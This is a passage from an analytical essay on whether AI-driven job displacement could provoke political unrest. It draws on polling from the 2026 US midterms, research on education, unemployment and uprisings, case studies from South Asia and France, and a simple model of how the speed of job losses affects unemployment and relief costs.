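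Survey experiments can test more directly whether the fear of automation changes what people want from politics. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019). Zhang told some American workers about the effects of automation on jobs and then asked all the participants about welfare, immigration and trade. The information convinced people that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change the policies they supported.

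In another experiment, published in 2020, Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik asked Americans how the government should respond to a round of layoffs, and varied the cause of the layoffs. People mostly wanted trade protection, particularly when the jobs had gone abroad. They wanted more financial help for the workers only when bad management had caused the layoffs, not when new technology had. This supports the idea that blame matters, and suggests that the public could have less sympathy for workers displaced by AI than for those laid off because of bad management.

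Both experiments took place before ChatGPT, when few office workers had seen software do their jobs. Reading about automation is also very different from losing one's income to it, so the experiments are better evidence about how people respond to warnings than about how they would respond to mass unemployment.

### The midterm elections of 2026

The US midterms in November 2026 were the first national elections in which AI was a prominent issue. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. They also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia with platforms that included a hard line on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Merchant's *A generative election* (2026) cites a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 races had run advertisements against technology companies or data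 centres.

How much AI influenced voters depends on how pollsters ask:

| Question | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote (*New York Times*/Siena) | Under 0.5% |
| Gave AI as what drove their vote (Cygnal, a Republican polling firm) | 1% |
| Called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (NBC exit poll) | 56% |

The first figure comes from *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the second from *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), and the third from *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). The figures are compatible because a voter can name only one most important issue but can call AI, inflation, health care and crime all major factors. The low figures probably understate AI's influence, because someone worried about electricity bills or job security may name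 the economy instead. The high figure probably overstates it, because people readily agree that an issue matters when a pollster brings it up.

Journalists disagree about how much AI affected the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centres contributed to the Democratic victories. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide how people voted, except in some local races and ballot measures. Hashim's view fits the polls better. A party that wins by such wide margins is usually benefiting from something broader than one new issue.

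The local results were much clearer. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states. Some measures banned data centres altogether, while others banned only large ones or advised town councils. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 21 of the measures were in Ohio. Places that hold such votes tend to be those where opponents have already organised, so the results exaggerate national opposition. Still, 71% of Ohioans in an October poll favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, and *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that large majorities of voters nationally opposed building them in their own communities.

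### Do elections absorb the anger?

Elections have given opponents of data centres a good alternative to violence, because they could vote against a project and win. The day after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data centre capacity. Veilleux-Lepage argues that people turn to violence when they see no legitimate way to get what they want. If so, these victories should make attacks less likely. Tech Policy Press' *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* makes a similar case. Only a month has passed since the vote, far too little time to tell whether threats against local officials have declined.

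Jobs are harder to protect through elections. The voters Trapnell describes were worried about water, electricity, noise and land, which a town can protect by refusing a building permit. But banning data centres doesn't protect a town's accountants, because the software that replaces them can run in another state, so voters who expected the bans to save their jobs would be disappointed. Mills reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a panel that voters were angry less about any one use of AI than about a world that seemed to be slipping out of their control. A local ban may restore some sense of control for a while.

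National governments could do more by taxing AI profits, paying displaced workers or slowing automation. Whether this calms people will depend on whether the help arrives and is what they wanted. After the job losses from Chinese imports, many Americans voted for politicians who promised to bring factories back, but manufacturing employment never returned to its 2000 level. They still kept voting in large numbers, so people seem able to tolerate a good deal of disappointment without giving up on elections.

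Elections and protests can also go together, because the same freedoms allow both. The record of financial crises suggests that protests and votes for radical parties can increase at the same time, and a democracy hit by a severe AI shock would probably have more of both. Most of those protests would not threaten the state.

Votes can do more damage than riots if they go to a party that intends to end elections. In Germany, Heinrich Brüning's government cut spending and raised taxes during the Depression. Gregori Galofré-Vilà and colleagues (2021) found that the Nazi vote rose more in districts where these measures hit harder. The party went from under 3% of the vote in 1928 to 37% in July 1932. Hitler became chancellor the following January, and within six months the Nazis were the only legal party.

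## Whether it matters who loses

The political effect of an economic loss can depend on who suffers it. A 2008 study by Gary King and colleagues found that in Germany during the Depression, unemployed workers turned mostly to the Communists, while the Nazis gained more among people who had become poorer but were in little danger of unemployment, such as shopkeepers and small farmers.

Writers who expect AI to cause upheaval often claim that losses among educated young people are especially dangerous. Turchin's reason is that such people compete for elite positions. A simpler reason is that they know how to organise a protest, have time for one and don't yet have much to lose. The evidence is indirect, because nobody has managed to compare what happened after equal losses among educated young people and among everyone else.

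### Schooling without jobs

The Arab Spring of 2011 is the standard example. Campante and Chor point out in *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?* (2012) that eight of the 20 countries where average schooling grew most between 1980 and 2010 belonged to the Arab League, including Tunisia, Egypt and Libya. Egypt, Tunisia and Yemen combined large gains in schooling with above-average unemployment, and all three had mass uprisings. Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates had low unemployment and no mass protests, though their rulers also had a lot of oil money to share among few citizens.

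Campante and Chor explain the pattern with opportunity cost. Education makes people better at both paid work and politics, so they put more of their skill into politics when work pays badly. A lawyer who can earn $800 a day gives up far more wages to attend a demonstration than a cashier who can earn $120. If both lose their jobs, neither gives up any wages, so the lawyer's reason to stay away shrinks much more. The effect should be stronger for demonstrations than for voting, which takes less time.

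Campante and Chor checked this against a survey from 2005 to 2007 that asked people in 40 countries whether they had attended a lawful demonstration or might do so. Among people with at least some secondary education, willingness to demonstrate was higher in countries where schooling had grown quickly, but only if unemployment was also high. There was no clear pattern like this for voting. In a companion paper, *The People Want the Fall of the Regime*, they also compared individuals and found that education was more strongly associated with protest among people who earned less than their schooling and background would predict. This is the closest anyone has come to testing the claim about disappointed graduates, but the causation could run the other way, since someone who puts activism before a career will also earn less than expected.

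They then looked at whether countries changed their leader in each five-year period from 1990 to 2009. When unemployment was about six percentage points higher, the probability of a new leader rose by about 36%. Seven-tenths of that increase came from unemployment itself, and the rest came from the combination of unemployment with rising education. This suggests that most of the political risk would exist regardless of who lost their jobs.

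These changes of leader include ordinary election defeats. Outside the Middle East, 19 countries had both high unemployment and large gains in schooling, and 13 of them changed leader between 2005 and 2009. Of the eight Middle Eastern countries in the same position, only Iran and Iraq did. On a scale of democracy from 0 to 10, the first group averaged 8.3 and the second 1.1. Campante and Chor suggest that elections gave people an outlet for discontent that they lacked under the Arab dictators. If they are right, the same mixture of education and unemployment in a rich democracy would mostly lead to governments losing elections.

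Kazakhstan was the one undemocratic country outside the region with the same mixture, and Campante and Chor wrote that they "would not be shocked" by instability there. In January 2022 a rise in fuel prices set off protests across Kazakhstan in which more than 200 people died, although the president stayed in power with the help of Russian-led troops. The prediction is impressive, but it had no time limit, and unrest at some point in ten years is not unusual in a dictatorship. Campante and Chor also thought China might become less stable if it could not find work for its graduates. China's official youth unemployment rate passed 20% in 2023 without an uprising.

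It is also doubtful that unemployed graduates made up most of the crowds, since many of the Egyptians who protested had careers. In an April 2011 poll, 28% of Egyptians said they had joined the protests. Of these, 64% gave low living standards or a lack of jobs as their main reason, and 19% gave a lack of democracy. But Mark Beissinger, Amaney Jamal and Kevin Mazur found in later surveys that Egypt's protesters were mostly middle-class and middle-aged, while Tunisia's were younger and came from a wider range of classes.

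### Large young populations

A related theory is that instability comes from the number of young people rather than their education. Urdal (2012), in *A Clash of Generations?*, summarises several tests of it, using the share of adults (people aged 15 and over) who are between 15 and 24. Between 1950 and 2000, each additional percentage point raised the risk that an armed conflict would start by more than 4%. Where young people made up over 35% of adults, the risk was about two and a half times that of a country with a typical rich country's age structure. The tests counted any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year, so most were much smaller than a full civil war.

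Fearon and Laitin had found no such effect, and Urdal thinks this is because they divided the number of young people by the whole population, including children. Two countries of 100 million people might each have 20 million aged 15 to 24, but one might have 45 million children and the other 20 million. Both have a youth share of 20% by Fearon and Laitin's measure, but the shares are 36% and 25% by Urdal's, which leaves out children. Urdal's measure makes more sense if the trouble comes from young adults competing with older ones for jobs, because children don't compete for them.

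Urdal's results on education go against the popular theory. Urdal and Bilal Barakat studied 120 countries from 1970 to 2000 and found that large numbers of young men raised the risk of armed conflict more where few of them had been to secondary school. Rapid growth in secondary or higher education did not add to that risk. Urdal's 2006 analysis had linked university expansion in countries with young populations to more terrorism, but not to more riots or armed conflict. The question is still open, because other cross-country studies do link growing youth populations and expanding education to more violence, even where youth unemployment is low.

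The two bodies of research are consistent if education changes the form discontent takes. A guerrilla army can recruit unemployed people with little schooling for low pay, whereas unemployed graduates are more likely to organise a march. This would explain why education appears to reduce armed conflict in Urdal's data but increase protest in Campante and Chor's. It does not explain why, in Urdal's study of 55 large cities in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2006, large numbers of young men were generally not associated with more violence or more peaceful protest.

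Young people were only about 15% of adults in the median rich country in 2000, compared with 35% or more in 44 developing countries. Rich countries would therefore enter an AI shock with a low risk of the kind of conflict Urdal studies, and AI cannot raise that risk by making their populations younger.

### Sri Lanka, Bangladesh and Nepal

Youth-led protests brought down three South Asian governments between 2022 and 2025. Graduate unemployment had long been a problem in the region, but its role differed greatly from case to case.

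Sri Lanka ran out of foreign currency in 2022 and could not pay for enough fuel or medicine. Power cuts lasted up to 13 hours a day and inflation passed 50%. In July, crowds overran the official residence of President Gotabaya Rajapaksa. Soldiers there fired some shots but did not massacre the crowd, and the air force flew Rajapaksa out of the country. The shortages hit nearly everybody, and Rajapaksa's government had recently given public jobs to about 50,000 unemployed graduates. Educated young people without suitable work were much more central to the revolt of April 1971, when a Marxist movement attacked police stations across the island. The army and police stayed loyal and broke that revolt within weeks.

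Bangladesh is the best recent case for the graduate theory. In June 2024 a court restored a rule that reserved 30% of civil service jobs for the families of veterans of the 1971 independence war. About 12% of Bangladeshis with higher education were unemployed, compared with 3.5% of the whole workforce, and more than 300,000 people would apply for some 3,000 posts in a single recruitment round. Students protested against the quota, and security forces and government supporters attacked them. The Supreme Court cut the reserved share to 5% in July, but by then hundreds of people were dead and the protesters wanted Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina to resign. On 5 August the army declined to shoot at the crowds marching on the capital, and Hasina fled to India. The United Nations later estimated that as many as 1,400 people had died.

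A shortage of graduate jobs started the movement in Bangladesh, but the dispute over recruitment probably wouldn't have become a revolution without the killings. Many students also saw the quota as a way for the ruling party to reward its own supporters, so they felt cheated out of jobs rather than unlucky.

In September 2025, Nepal's ban on 26 social media platforms set off protests. Police killed 19 people on the first day, and the prime minister resigned on the second. The army mostly stayed in its barracks until that evening, then took over the streets and negotiated with young activists. A lack of good jobs was part of the background, but young Nepalis usually respond to it by leaving the country. Workers abroad send home money worth more than a quarter of Nepal's GDP.

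The soldiers' behaviour separates these cases from failed uprisings better than unemployment does. Morocco had much higher youth unemployment than Nepal, but its king kept the throne through the protests of 2025. In Kenya in 2024, protesters broke into parliament over new taxes. The security forces stayed loyal, and President William Ruto dropped the taxes and remained in office. Iran's government killed hundreds of people to suppress the protests of 2022. In Madagascar in 2025, young people protested against power and water cuts, and an elite army unit joined them. The unit's colonel then became president, which made the result at least partly a coup.

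All of these countries are poor or middle-income, and several are authoritarian. Their governments could not easily borrow to gain time, and in Bangladesh the opposition had boycotted the last election. A displaced programmer in Germany or Canada would have unemployment benefits and a realistic chance to help vote the government out.

### The French student protests

France's youth-led protests in 2026, the largest in a rich democracy that year, started among people too young to have a degree, although commentators soon connected them with Turchin's theory of too many graduates. Wonkhe's *What is going on with student protests in France?* (2026) describes the September protests as dominated by the lycées, upper secondary schools for 15- to 18-year-olds. *France's students in revolt* (Bouchardon, 2026), a sympathetic account from the left, reports that the first blockades were in the poorer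 towns around Paris, where pupils were angry about crumbling buildings and a shortage of teachers.

Universities and well-equipped private schools joined in solidarity, which suggests that the state of school buildings was not the only cause. In an interview republished as Réseau Bastille's *Mouvement lycéen* (2026), the sociologist Romain Huët blames the pressure of university selection, especially Parcoursup, the national admissions system, which makes teenagers plan their careers and then compete to carry out those plans. Dubet's *Mobilisation lycéenne* (2026) lists Parcoursup alongside staff shortages and the complicated timetables that followed a reform of the school-leaving exam.

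By late October, trade unions and yellow-vest activists had joined, and there had been violence in dozens of cities. Reuters' *French Students Vow More Protests Despite Macron Government's Concessions* (2026) reports that the government offered to cap the size of some classes, lend €4 billion for school repairs, replace Parcoursup by 2028 and create 15,000 more places in higher education. None of these concessions concerned AI. By early November the wider movement was about high prices and poor public services, and it had brought out hundreds of thousands of people over three weekends, according to Euronews' *Students block high schools across France ahead of general strike* (2026). Turnout was considerably lower at the next national day of action covered in Euronews' *France protests* (2026), at the start of December. The concessions may have worked, or people may have been tired.

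AI could still have had an indirect influence. Planning a career at 17 is more stressful if employers are cutting entry-level graduate jobs, and French firms have reduced permanent hiring of young people most in occupations exposed to AI. Nobody has shown that pupils were reacting to this. Researchers could test it by asking them, or by checking whether blockades were more common at schools whose recent leavers had gone into exposed occupations. For now, the protests fit the evidence on spending cuts better than any theory about AI. If the theory of surplus graduates is right, though, the concession of 15,000 extra places could backfire, because it would send more graduates into the job market around 2030, when there may be fewer jobs for them.

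The French protests also affected the polls, and young people who start a protest can't choose which party gains from it. In late October, the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen had 32% to 33.5% support for the 2027 presidential election, compared with 17% for the hard-left leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon. Reuters attributes part of Le Pen's advantage to a sense that the authorities were struggling to keep order.

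### Inequality between people and between groups

One way to test whether it matters who loses is to check whether unequal countries have more civil wars. Fearon and Laitin found no powerful relationship using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality between individuals on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has everything). Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch (2014) argue in *Square Pegs in Round Holes* that the Gini coefficient misses the inequality that matters for war because it ignores which groups people belong to.

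The two invented countries below each have two ethnic groups of equal size. In both, half the population earns 50 and the other half earns 150.

| | Average income, group X | Average income, group Y | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich and poor in both groups | 100 | 100 | 0.25 |
| All of X poor, all of Y rich | 50 | 150 | 0.25 |

The second country has much more horizontal inequality, meaning inequality between groups. Its poor people share a language, live near each other and may already have their own leaders and parties. They can also see that the other group is better off, and may conclude that the state favours it.

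Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethno-nationalist Civil War*, tested this across the world. They combined maps of where ethnic groups live with estimates of how wealthy each area is, which gave an income for each group. They then measured how far each group was from the national average:

inequality = (log(g / G))²

Here g is the group's income per head and G is the country's. Because the logarithm is squared, a group half as rich as the average and a group twice as rich both score 0.48. A group 10% below the average scores only 0.01.

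In highly unequal societies, both rich and poor groups fought more often than groups near the average. A poor group may rebel because it feels cheated, and a rich one because it resents subsidizing the others. Slovenia, for example, was the richest republic in Yugoslavia and one of the first two to declare independence in 1991. Most theories of unrest cover only the losers, but a region that grew rich from AI while the rest of the country declined might also prefer to leave rather than share the proceeds.

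One weakness of this evidence is that it measures the wealth of places rather than people. If two groups live in the same city, the method gives them similar incomes even if one owns the shops and the other cleans them. Cederman, Weidmann and Bormann (2015), in *Triangulating horizontal inequality*, accept that the link between group inequality and conflict is still controversial, partly because group wealth is so hard to measure. Poor groups are also often shut out of government, so it is hard to tell whether poverty or exclusion drives them to fight. The results also concern ethnic civil wars, which are rare in rich democracies. The long violent campaigns in Northern Ireland and the Basque Country killed far fewer people than a typical civil war.

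### Which groups AI would hurt

In the United States, the losses would not follow ethnic lines closely. The Pew Research Center estimated in 2023 that 24% of Asian workers, 20% of white workers, 15% of Black workers and 13% of Hispanic workers were in the jobs most exposed to AI. If AI cut pay in those jobs by 30% and left other pay alone, average pay would fall by roughly 7% for Asian workers and 4% for Hispanic workers. Asian and white workers earn more on average, so the pay gap between ethnic groups would narrow slightly. A real shock could have different effects, particularly if displaced professionals took jobs from people with less education.

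Losses could be more uneven across regions, because office work is concentrated in large cities. Where regions also differ in language or ethnicity, job losses could set locals against newcomers. In July 2024 the government of Karnataka, the Indian state whose capital is the software centre of Bengaluru, approved a bill to reserve half of management jobs and 70% of other jobs for local people. It shelved the bill within days after companies objected. The software industry was still a major employer at the time, and the pressure to revive such a law would be greater if AI shrank the industry.

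Age is the clearest dividing line so far, because the employment gap in the Stanford payroll data affects workers in their early twenties. But generations make poor rebel groups. Young people live among their parents and often depend on them, and everyone eventually leaves the group by getting older. Older voters may well also side with their children who can't find work.

Job losses could also divide people by political party. In the 2024 US presidential election, about 56% of graduates voted for Kamala Harris, compared with about 42% of people without a degree. Losses among professionals would therefore fall somewhat more on Democrats, but more than four in ten graduates voted for someone else. The division would be much sharper if a government helped only its own supporters. Bangladesh's quota similarly turned a general shortage of jobs into a dispute between families with and without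 the right connections. If AI made private jobs scarcer, more people would compete for government jobs, which politicians in many countries already hand out along ethnic, religious or party lines. AI could therefore increase horizontal inequality even if it displaced every group equally.

Losses that cut across all these lines are less likely to start an ethnic war, because the losers have no common territory or leaders. Such losses could still produce a broad urban protest like Sri Lanka's, in which people who usually disagreed shared a complaint.

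### What professionals have to lose

Displaced professionals have more to lose than the typical rebel, which should make them less dangerous. In 2022 the median American household headed by a college graduate had a net worth of about $464,000, compared with $107,000 for households headed by someone with only a high school diploma. Much of the graduates' wealth is in a house or a pension, which its owner would not want to risk in a revolution. A professional who goes to prison may also lose a licence to practise. Campante and Chor count only the wages a protester gives up, so their theory probably overstates how quickly losing a job would turn a lawyer into a rebel.

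Professionals also tend to have other job options, as labourers near manufacturing towns did in 1830, and their savings give them time to look. Even if AI shrank many professions at once, most people would probably spend months applying for jobs before they thought about politics. By then they might have lost touch with the colleagues they could have organised with.

Age matters more for armed violence than for protest. Samuel Huntington, whom Urdal quotes, thought that the people who go out and kill others are generally males between 16 and 30. The median American lawyer is in their mid-forties, so lawyers seem unlikely to take up arms, though they might march, as middle-aged professionals did in Cairo in 2011.

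The counter-argument is weakest for people at the start of their careers. The median American household headed by someone under 35 had a net worth of $39,000 in 2022. At $5,000 a month in spending, that would last less than eight months, even if the household could sell everything it owned. Many of these people have degrees and student debt but no house. They also overlap with the age group that Campante and Chor found most relevant to the Arab Spring. Between 1980 and 2010, the share of adults aged 15 to 24 fell in Tunisia, but the share aged 25 to 39 rose considerably in every country that had a significant uprising. The AI employment gap currently stops at about 25. If it spread to people in their thirties, it would affect workers who had come to rely on a professional salary but had not had time to save much of it.

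## Whether speed matters, and whether governments can keep up

The same number of lost jobs could do more harm if the losses came quickly, because finding work tends to take longer when many others are searching at the same time. A household with eight months of savings can get through six months without a salary, but not two years. Some scholars also argue that rapid economic change is destabilising even when it makes a country richer.

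### Olson and Huntington on rapid change

In *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963), the American economist Mancur Olson disputed the belief, then common in Washington, that economic growth would keep poor countries peaceful. He argued that fast growth breaks up castes, guilds and extended families, and leaves many people without a settled place in society. Some fall below the position they grew up in. Others get rich while the old elite still holds political power and prestige. Both groups have reasons to want a different order.

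Olson also thought that rapid growth could make most people poorer. If five people earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 before a boom and 15, 25, 35, 60 and 115 after it, average income rises from 40 to 50, but the median falls from 40 to 35 and three of the five are worse off. The American Interest's *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (2006), an essay on Olson's article, gives two further reasons: investment leaves less for people to consume today, and growth often brings inflation, which raises prices faster than wages. Countries new to industry also had few institutions to support people who lost out.

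The historical evidence in the article was thin. Olson pointed to Russia before 1917 and Cuba before Castro, both of which had grown quickly, but also to the rising Communist vote in Czechoslovakia in the 1950s, when the Communists controlled the elections. Olson did not claim that growth alone could explain instability. A footnote adds that the argument would fit the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand "least of all", because their institutions had developed amid rapid change from the beginning. Anyone who applies Olson to AI in America therefore has to argue that AI would bring faster change than those institutions have coped with before.

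The political scientist Samuel Huntington put institutions at the centre of a similar argument in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968). Most American scholars then assumed that growth, education and good government would advance together, as an essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2011) recounts. Huntington thought political decay was at least as likely. People who move to cities, learn to read and follow the news start to want more and to make demands on the government. If parties, courts and ministries develop too slowly to deal with those demands, people turn to strikes and riots, and officers turn to coups. Huntington summarised this in three ratios:

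social mobilisation / economic development = social frustration

social frustration / mobility opportunities = political participation

political participation / political institutionalisation = political instability

"Social mobilisation" here means people moving to cities, going to school and reading newspapers, not organising protests. "Mobility opportunities" are chances to get ahead. Nobody can measure most of these quantities, but the ratios show which factors Huntington thought would offset others. If AI raised economic development by 25% and halved people's chances of getting ahead, then by Huntington's formula instability would rise by 60% unless institutions became 60% stronger.

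Huntington argued that "modernity breeds stability, but modernization breeds instability". He was writing mainly about new states in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Rich countries have already been through most of what he called social mobilisation, so his theory applies to them only if AI could overwhelm strong institutions.

### What happens to governments in booms

Rapid growth has been less destabilising than Olson feared. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, tracked changes between democracy and dictatorship in 135 countries from 1950 to 1990, and called the idea that rapid growth destabilises regimes "simply false". After a year of falling incomes, 5.2% of democracies collapsed, compared with 1.7% after growth of less than 5% and 1.3% after faster growth.

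That conclusion is stronger than their data support. The rates imply only about five collapses in some 380 country-years of fast growth. With so few cases, the true risk could plausibly be as high as 3% a year, well above the rate for slower growth. Their method also treats successive dictatorships as one regime, so it doesn't count the Iranian Revolution, in which ayatollahs replaced a shah, as a change. Nor does it count riots or civil wars that leave the form of government intact.

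More importantly, data on national income per head cannot test Olson's point about the median. The boom in the five-person example would count as growth of 25%, although most people lost income. If AI raised output while cutting most people's wages, these data would show a boom even though most people were experiencing a slump. Rich democracies have little experience of that combination.

The same data are somewhat reassuring for rich democracies. No democracy with an income above $6,055 per head, roughly $18,000 in today's money, collapsed in 736 country-years, including years of recession. The study also supports Huntington more than Olson. As Huntington had expected, dictatorships were most likely to become democracies at middling incomes, although the evidence for the apparent stability of the richest dictatorships covers only 30 country-years.

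Bernhard, Nordstrom and Reenock (2001), in *Economic Performance, Institutional Intermediation, and Democratic Survival*, likewise found little support for Olson in earlier research, but they noted that most of it had tested the effect of positive growth, not of unusually fast growth. In their own study of 156 periods of democracy between 1919 and 1995, democracies in which one party controlled both parliament and the executive survived economic contractions better than those that divided power among a president and many parties. When the economy grew, the reverse was true. They explain the first result by arguing that a government that needs fewer people's consent can respond to a crisis sooner. The United States, with a separately elected president but only two main parties, falls between these two types.

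### The pool of displaced workers

A simple model shows how the pace of job losses affects the number of people out of work. Suppose that d million people lose their jobs to AI each year, and that those still looking find new ones at a rate of r per year. After t years, the number without work is

(d/r)(1 − e^(−rt))

At first the pool grows by almost d million a year. As it fills, more people leave it each year, and it levels off at d/r million. If r is 0.5, the average wait for a new job is two years. The table shows what happens when 20 million people lose their jobs, either evenly over 20 years or within four years.

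| Rate of finding work (r) | Out of work after 20 years of slow losses | Out of work after 4 years of fast losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 4.0 million | 12.6 million |
| 0.1 | 8.6 million | 16.5 million |

With r at 0.5, the fast losses leave 8.6 million people out of work at once, more than four times as many as the slow losses. Added to the 6.9 million Americans already unemployed, they would raise the unemployment rate to about 9%, a little below its 2009 peak of 10%. The slow losses would raise it to about 5%. But slow displacement is no safer if finding work takes long enough. With r at 0.1, an average wait of ten years, the slow losses also leave 8.6 million people out of work at once.

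In the model, as long as r stays at 0.5, each of the 20 million people waits two years for work on average, so together they spend 40 million years out of work in either scenario. Faster job losses concentrate the hardship into a shorter period without adding to the total. Speed is a separate danger only if this concentration itself does harm, for example because people are more willing to join a large protest than a small one, or because a crowded job market makes everyone's search longer.

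A crowded job market would probably increase the total time people spend out of work. Suppose employers could take on at most 2 million displaced people a year. The limit would never affect the slow scenario, in which only a million people lose their jobs each year. In the fast scenario, the number of people out of work would reach about 13 million after four years, and the total time out of work would rise from 40 million years to about 73 million.

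Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) found something similar in American earnings records. Men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs went on to lose the equivalent of 1.4 years of their former earnings if unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. Some of the difference may reflect which firms fail in recessions, but the finding is good evidence that losing a job is much worse when many others have lost theirs.

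The model leaves out graduates who never got a first job, the group where the Stanford payroll study finds the damage so far. It also counts a programmer who becomes a waiter as a success, ignores the possibility that AI will take over the new jobs too, and treats the country as one labour market. Economists attribute roughly 2 million lost American jobs to Chinese imports between 1999 and 2011. With those losses spread over the period and r at 0.5, the model would show well under half a million people out of work at any time, too few to notice in the national figures. But the losses fell on particular towns, where Autor, Dorn and Hanson found employment still depressed in 2019. A national average could likewise miss an AI shock concentrated in a few cities or professions.

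### The claim that AI will outrun adjustment

Many people who work on AI doubt that workers will have decades to adjust. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out that even the Industrial Revolution, which took decades, caused considerable disruption. They argue that retraining may fail if AI improves faster than large numbers of people can learn new skills. They also argue that unemployment insurance suits temporary slumps or the decline of a single industry, and would struggle if many industries shed workers at once.

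In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's four-sentence statement *We Must Act Now* (2026). It warns of an economic transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution "but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame", with large-scale job displacement among the risks. Anton Korinek, an economist who helped organise the statement, said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but might have a few years to adapt to AI. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that nearly 2,000 people had signed within days, including some as far apart politically as Paul Krugman and Niall Ferguson.

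Such broad agreement was possible partly because the statement is cautious. It describes what AI "may" and "could" do, and Fortune (2026) notes that it does not claim to have answers. The signatures show that many leading economists take a fast transformation seriously, but not how likely they think it is. The statement does not mention retraining or safety nets.

Michael Mazarr, a researcher interviewed by RAND (2026), compares adjusting to AI with Britain's response to industrialisation, when the country spent 50 to 75 years reforming child labour, workers' rights and the political system. He thinks countries now have only a couple of years to start working out the equivalent reforms. But having decades to adjust did not ensure that most people in Britain shared the gains. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real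 wages rose by only 12%. The Luddites' machine-breaking and the Swing riots both took place during this period.

### The case for slow adoption

Inventions usually take much longer to change workplaces than enthusiasts expect. Threshing machines took decades to spread. American factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s but gained little from them until the 1920s, because they first had to rearrange their buildings around them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between what AI can do in principle, the products companies build with it, and the changes organisations make to use those products. They expect these organisational changes to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators insist on caution.

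The slow automation of telephone exchanges in the United States protected the labour market as a whole much better than it protected the operators. An automatic switch existed by the 1890s, but AT&T did not start to replace its operators until about 1920, and took more than half a century to finish. Operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024) compared cities before and after the local exchange became automatic. They found that later generations of young women were as likely to have jobs as before, because offices and restaurants hired more of them. But the operators who lost their jobs were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who did work were more often in worse-paid occupations.

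AI may spread faster than switchboards because most of it is software that runs on machines people already own. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out, nearly 40% of working-age Americans said in a survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming that they used generative AI. Personal computers and the internet had spread more slowly. But asking a chatbot to draft an email is very different from reorganising a company so that it needs fewer people.

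Even if adoption is slow over the long run, jobs could disappear in short bursts. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that firms tend to delay automation layoffs until downturns, and Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that almost all American job losses in routine occupations, such as clerical and assembly work, since the 1980s had come during recessions. If AI eliminated 20 million jobs over 20 years, half in each of two two-year recessions, the pool would reach about 6.3 million each time with r at 0.5, three times the level under steady losses. A country could therefore match the slow scenario on average but come close to the fast one during recessions.

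### Whether relief reduces unrest

The best evidence that relief can prevent violence comes from India, where Maoist insurgents have fought the state for decades. From 2006 the government guaranteed each rural household up to 100 days of work a year at the minimum wage. It introduced the scheme in stages, so Thiemo Fetzer (2020) could compare districts before and after they joined. Before the guarantee, violence rose after poor monsoons cut farm incomes. Under the guarantee, more people took up the public work when the rains failed, and the link between rainfall and violence largely disappeared.

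Gaurav Khanna and Laura Zimmermann (2017), however, found that violence rose at first under the same scheme, perhaps because villagers who had gained something from the government gave the police more information about the insurgents. Aditya Dasgupta, Kishore Gawande and Devesh Kapur (2017) found that violence fell greatly in the longer run, but mainly in Andhra Pradesh, a state that ran the scheme well. A job guarantee seems to do little to reduce violence where officials cannot provide the work.

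The form of relief also matters. In the Philippines, Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston found that cash paid directly to poor families reduced conflict in the villages that received it. A programme that funded local building projects had increased conflict, apparently because insurgents attacked the projects to stop the government from winning support. In Liberia, Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan (2016) studied the effects of offering farm training and equipment to former fighters and other men at high risk of returning to violence, using an experiment. Those who took part spent less time on illegal work and showed less interest in fighting in a war across the border. Men still expecting a payment cut back most. This suggests that support keeps the peace partly by giving people future benefits to lose, which a one-off cheque would not do.

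These programmes helped very poor people in or near war zones, so they are weak evidence of how a displaced accountant would respond to a benefit worth a fraction of a former salary. Evidence from richer countries mostly concerns crime. Price Fishback, Ryan Johnson and Shawn Kantor (2010) estimated that a 10% increase in relief spending in American cities in the 1930s reduced property crime by about 1.5%. They suggest that relief jobs may have worked better than cash because the jobs also took up people's time. That fits the idea of opportunity cost and implies that generous cash benefits could ease people's money worries but leave them more time to attend demonstrations.

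Relief also doesn't prevent anger about other things. In 2020 the US government sent money to most households, and the official measure of poverty that counts such payments fell. That summer, millions of people still joined protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis.

### How fast governments can pay

The same episode shows that a rich government can find money quickly. Congress passed a relief act in late March 2020, and the first payments of $1,200 per adult reached bank accounts about two weeks later. The federal deficit that year was about $3.1 trillion, or 15% of GDP. Paying $40,000 a year to each of the 8.6 million people in the fast scenario would cost $344 billion, a little over 1% of American GDP. A poorer country that had to borrow in dollars would find such a cost much harder to bear.

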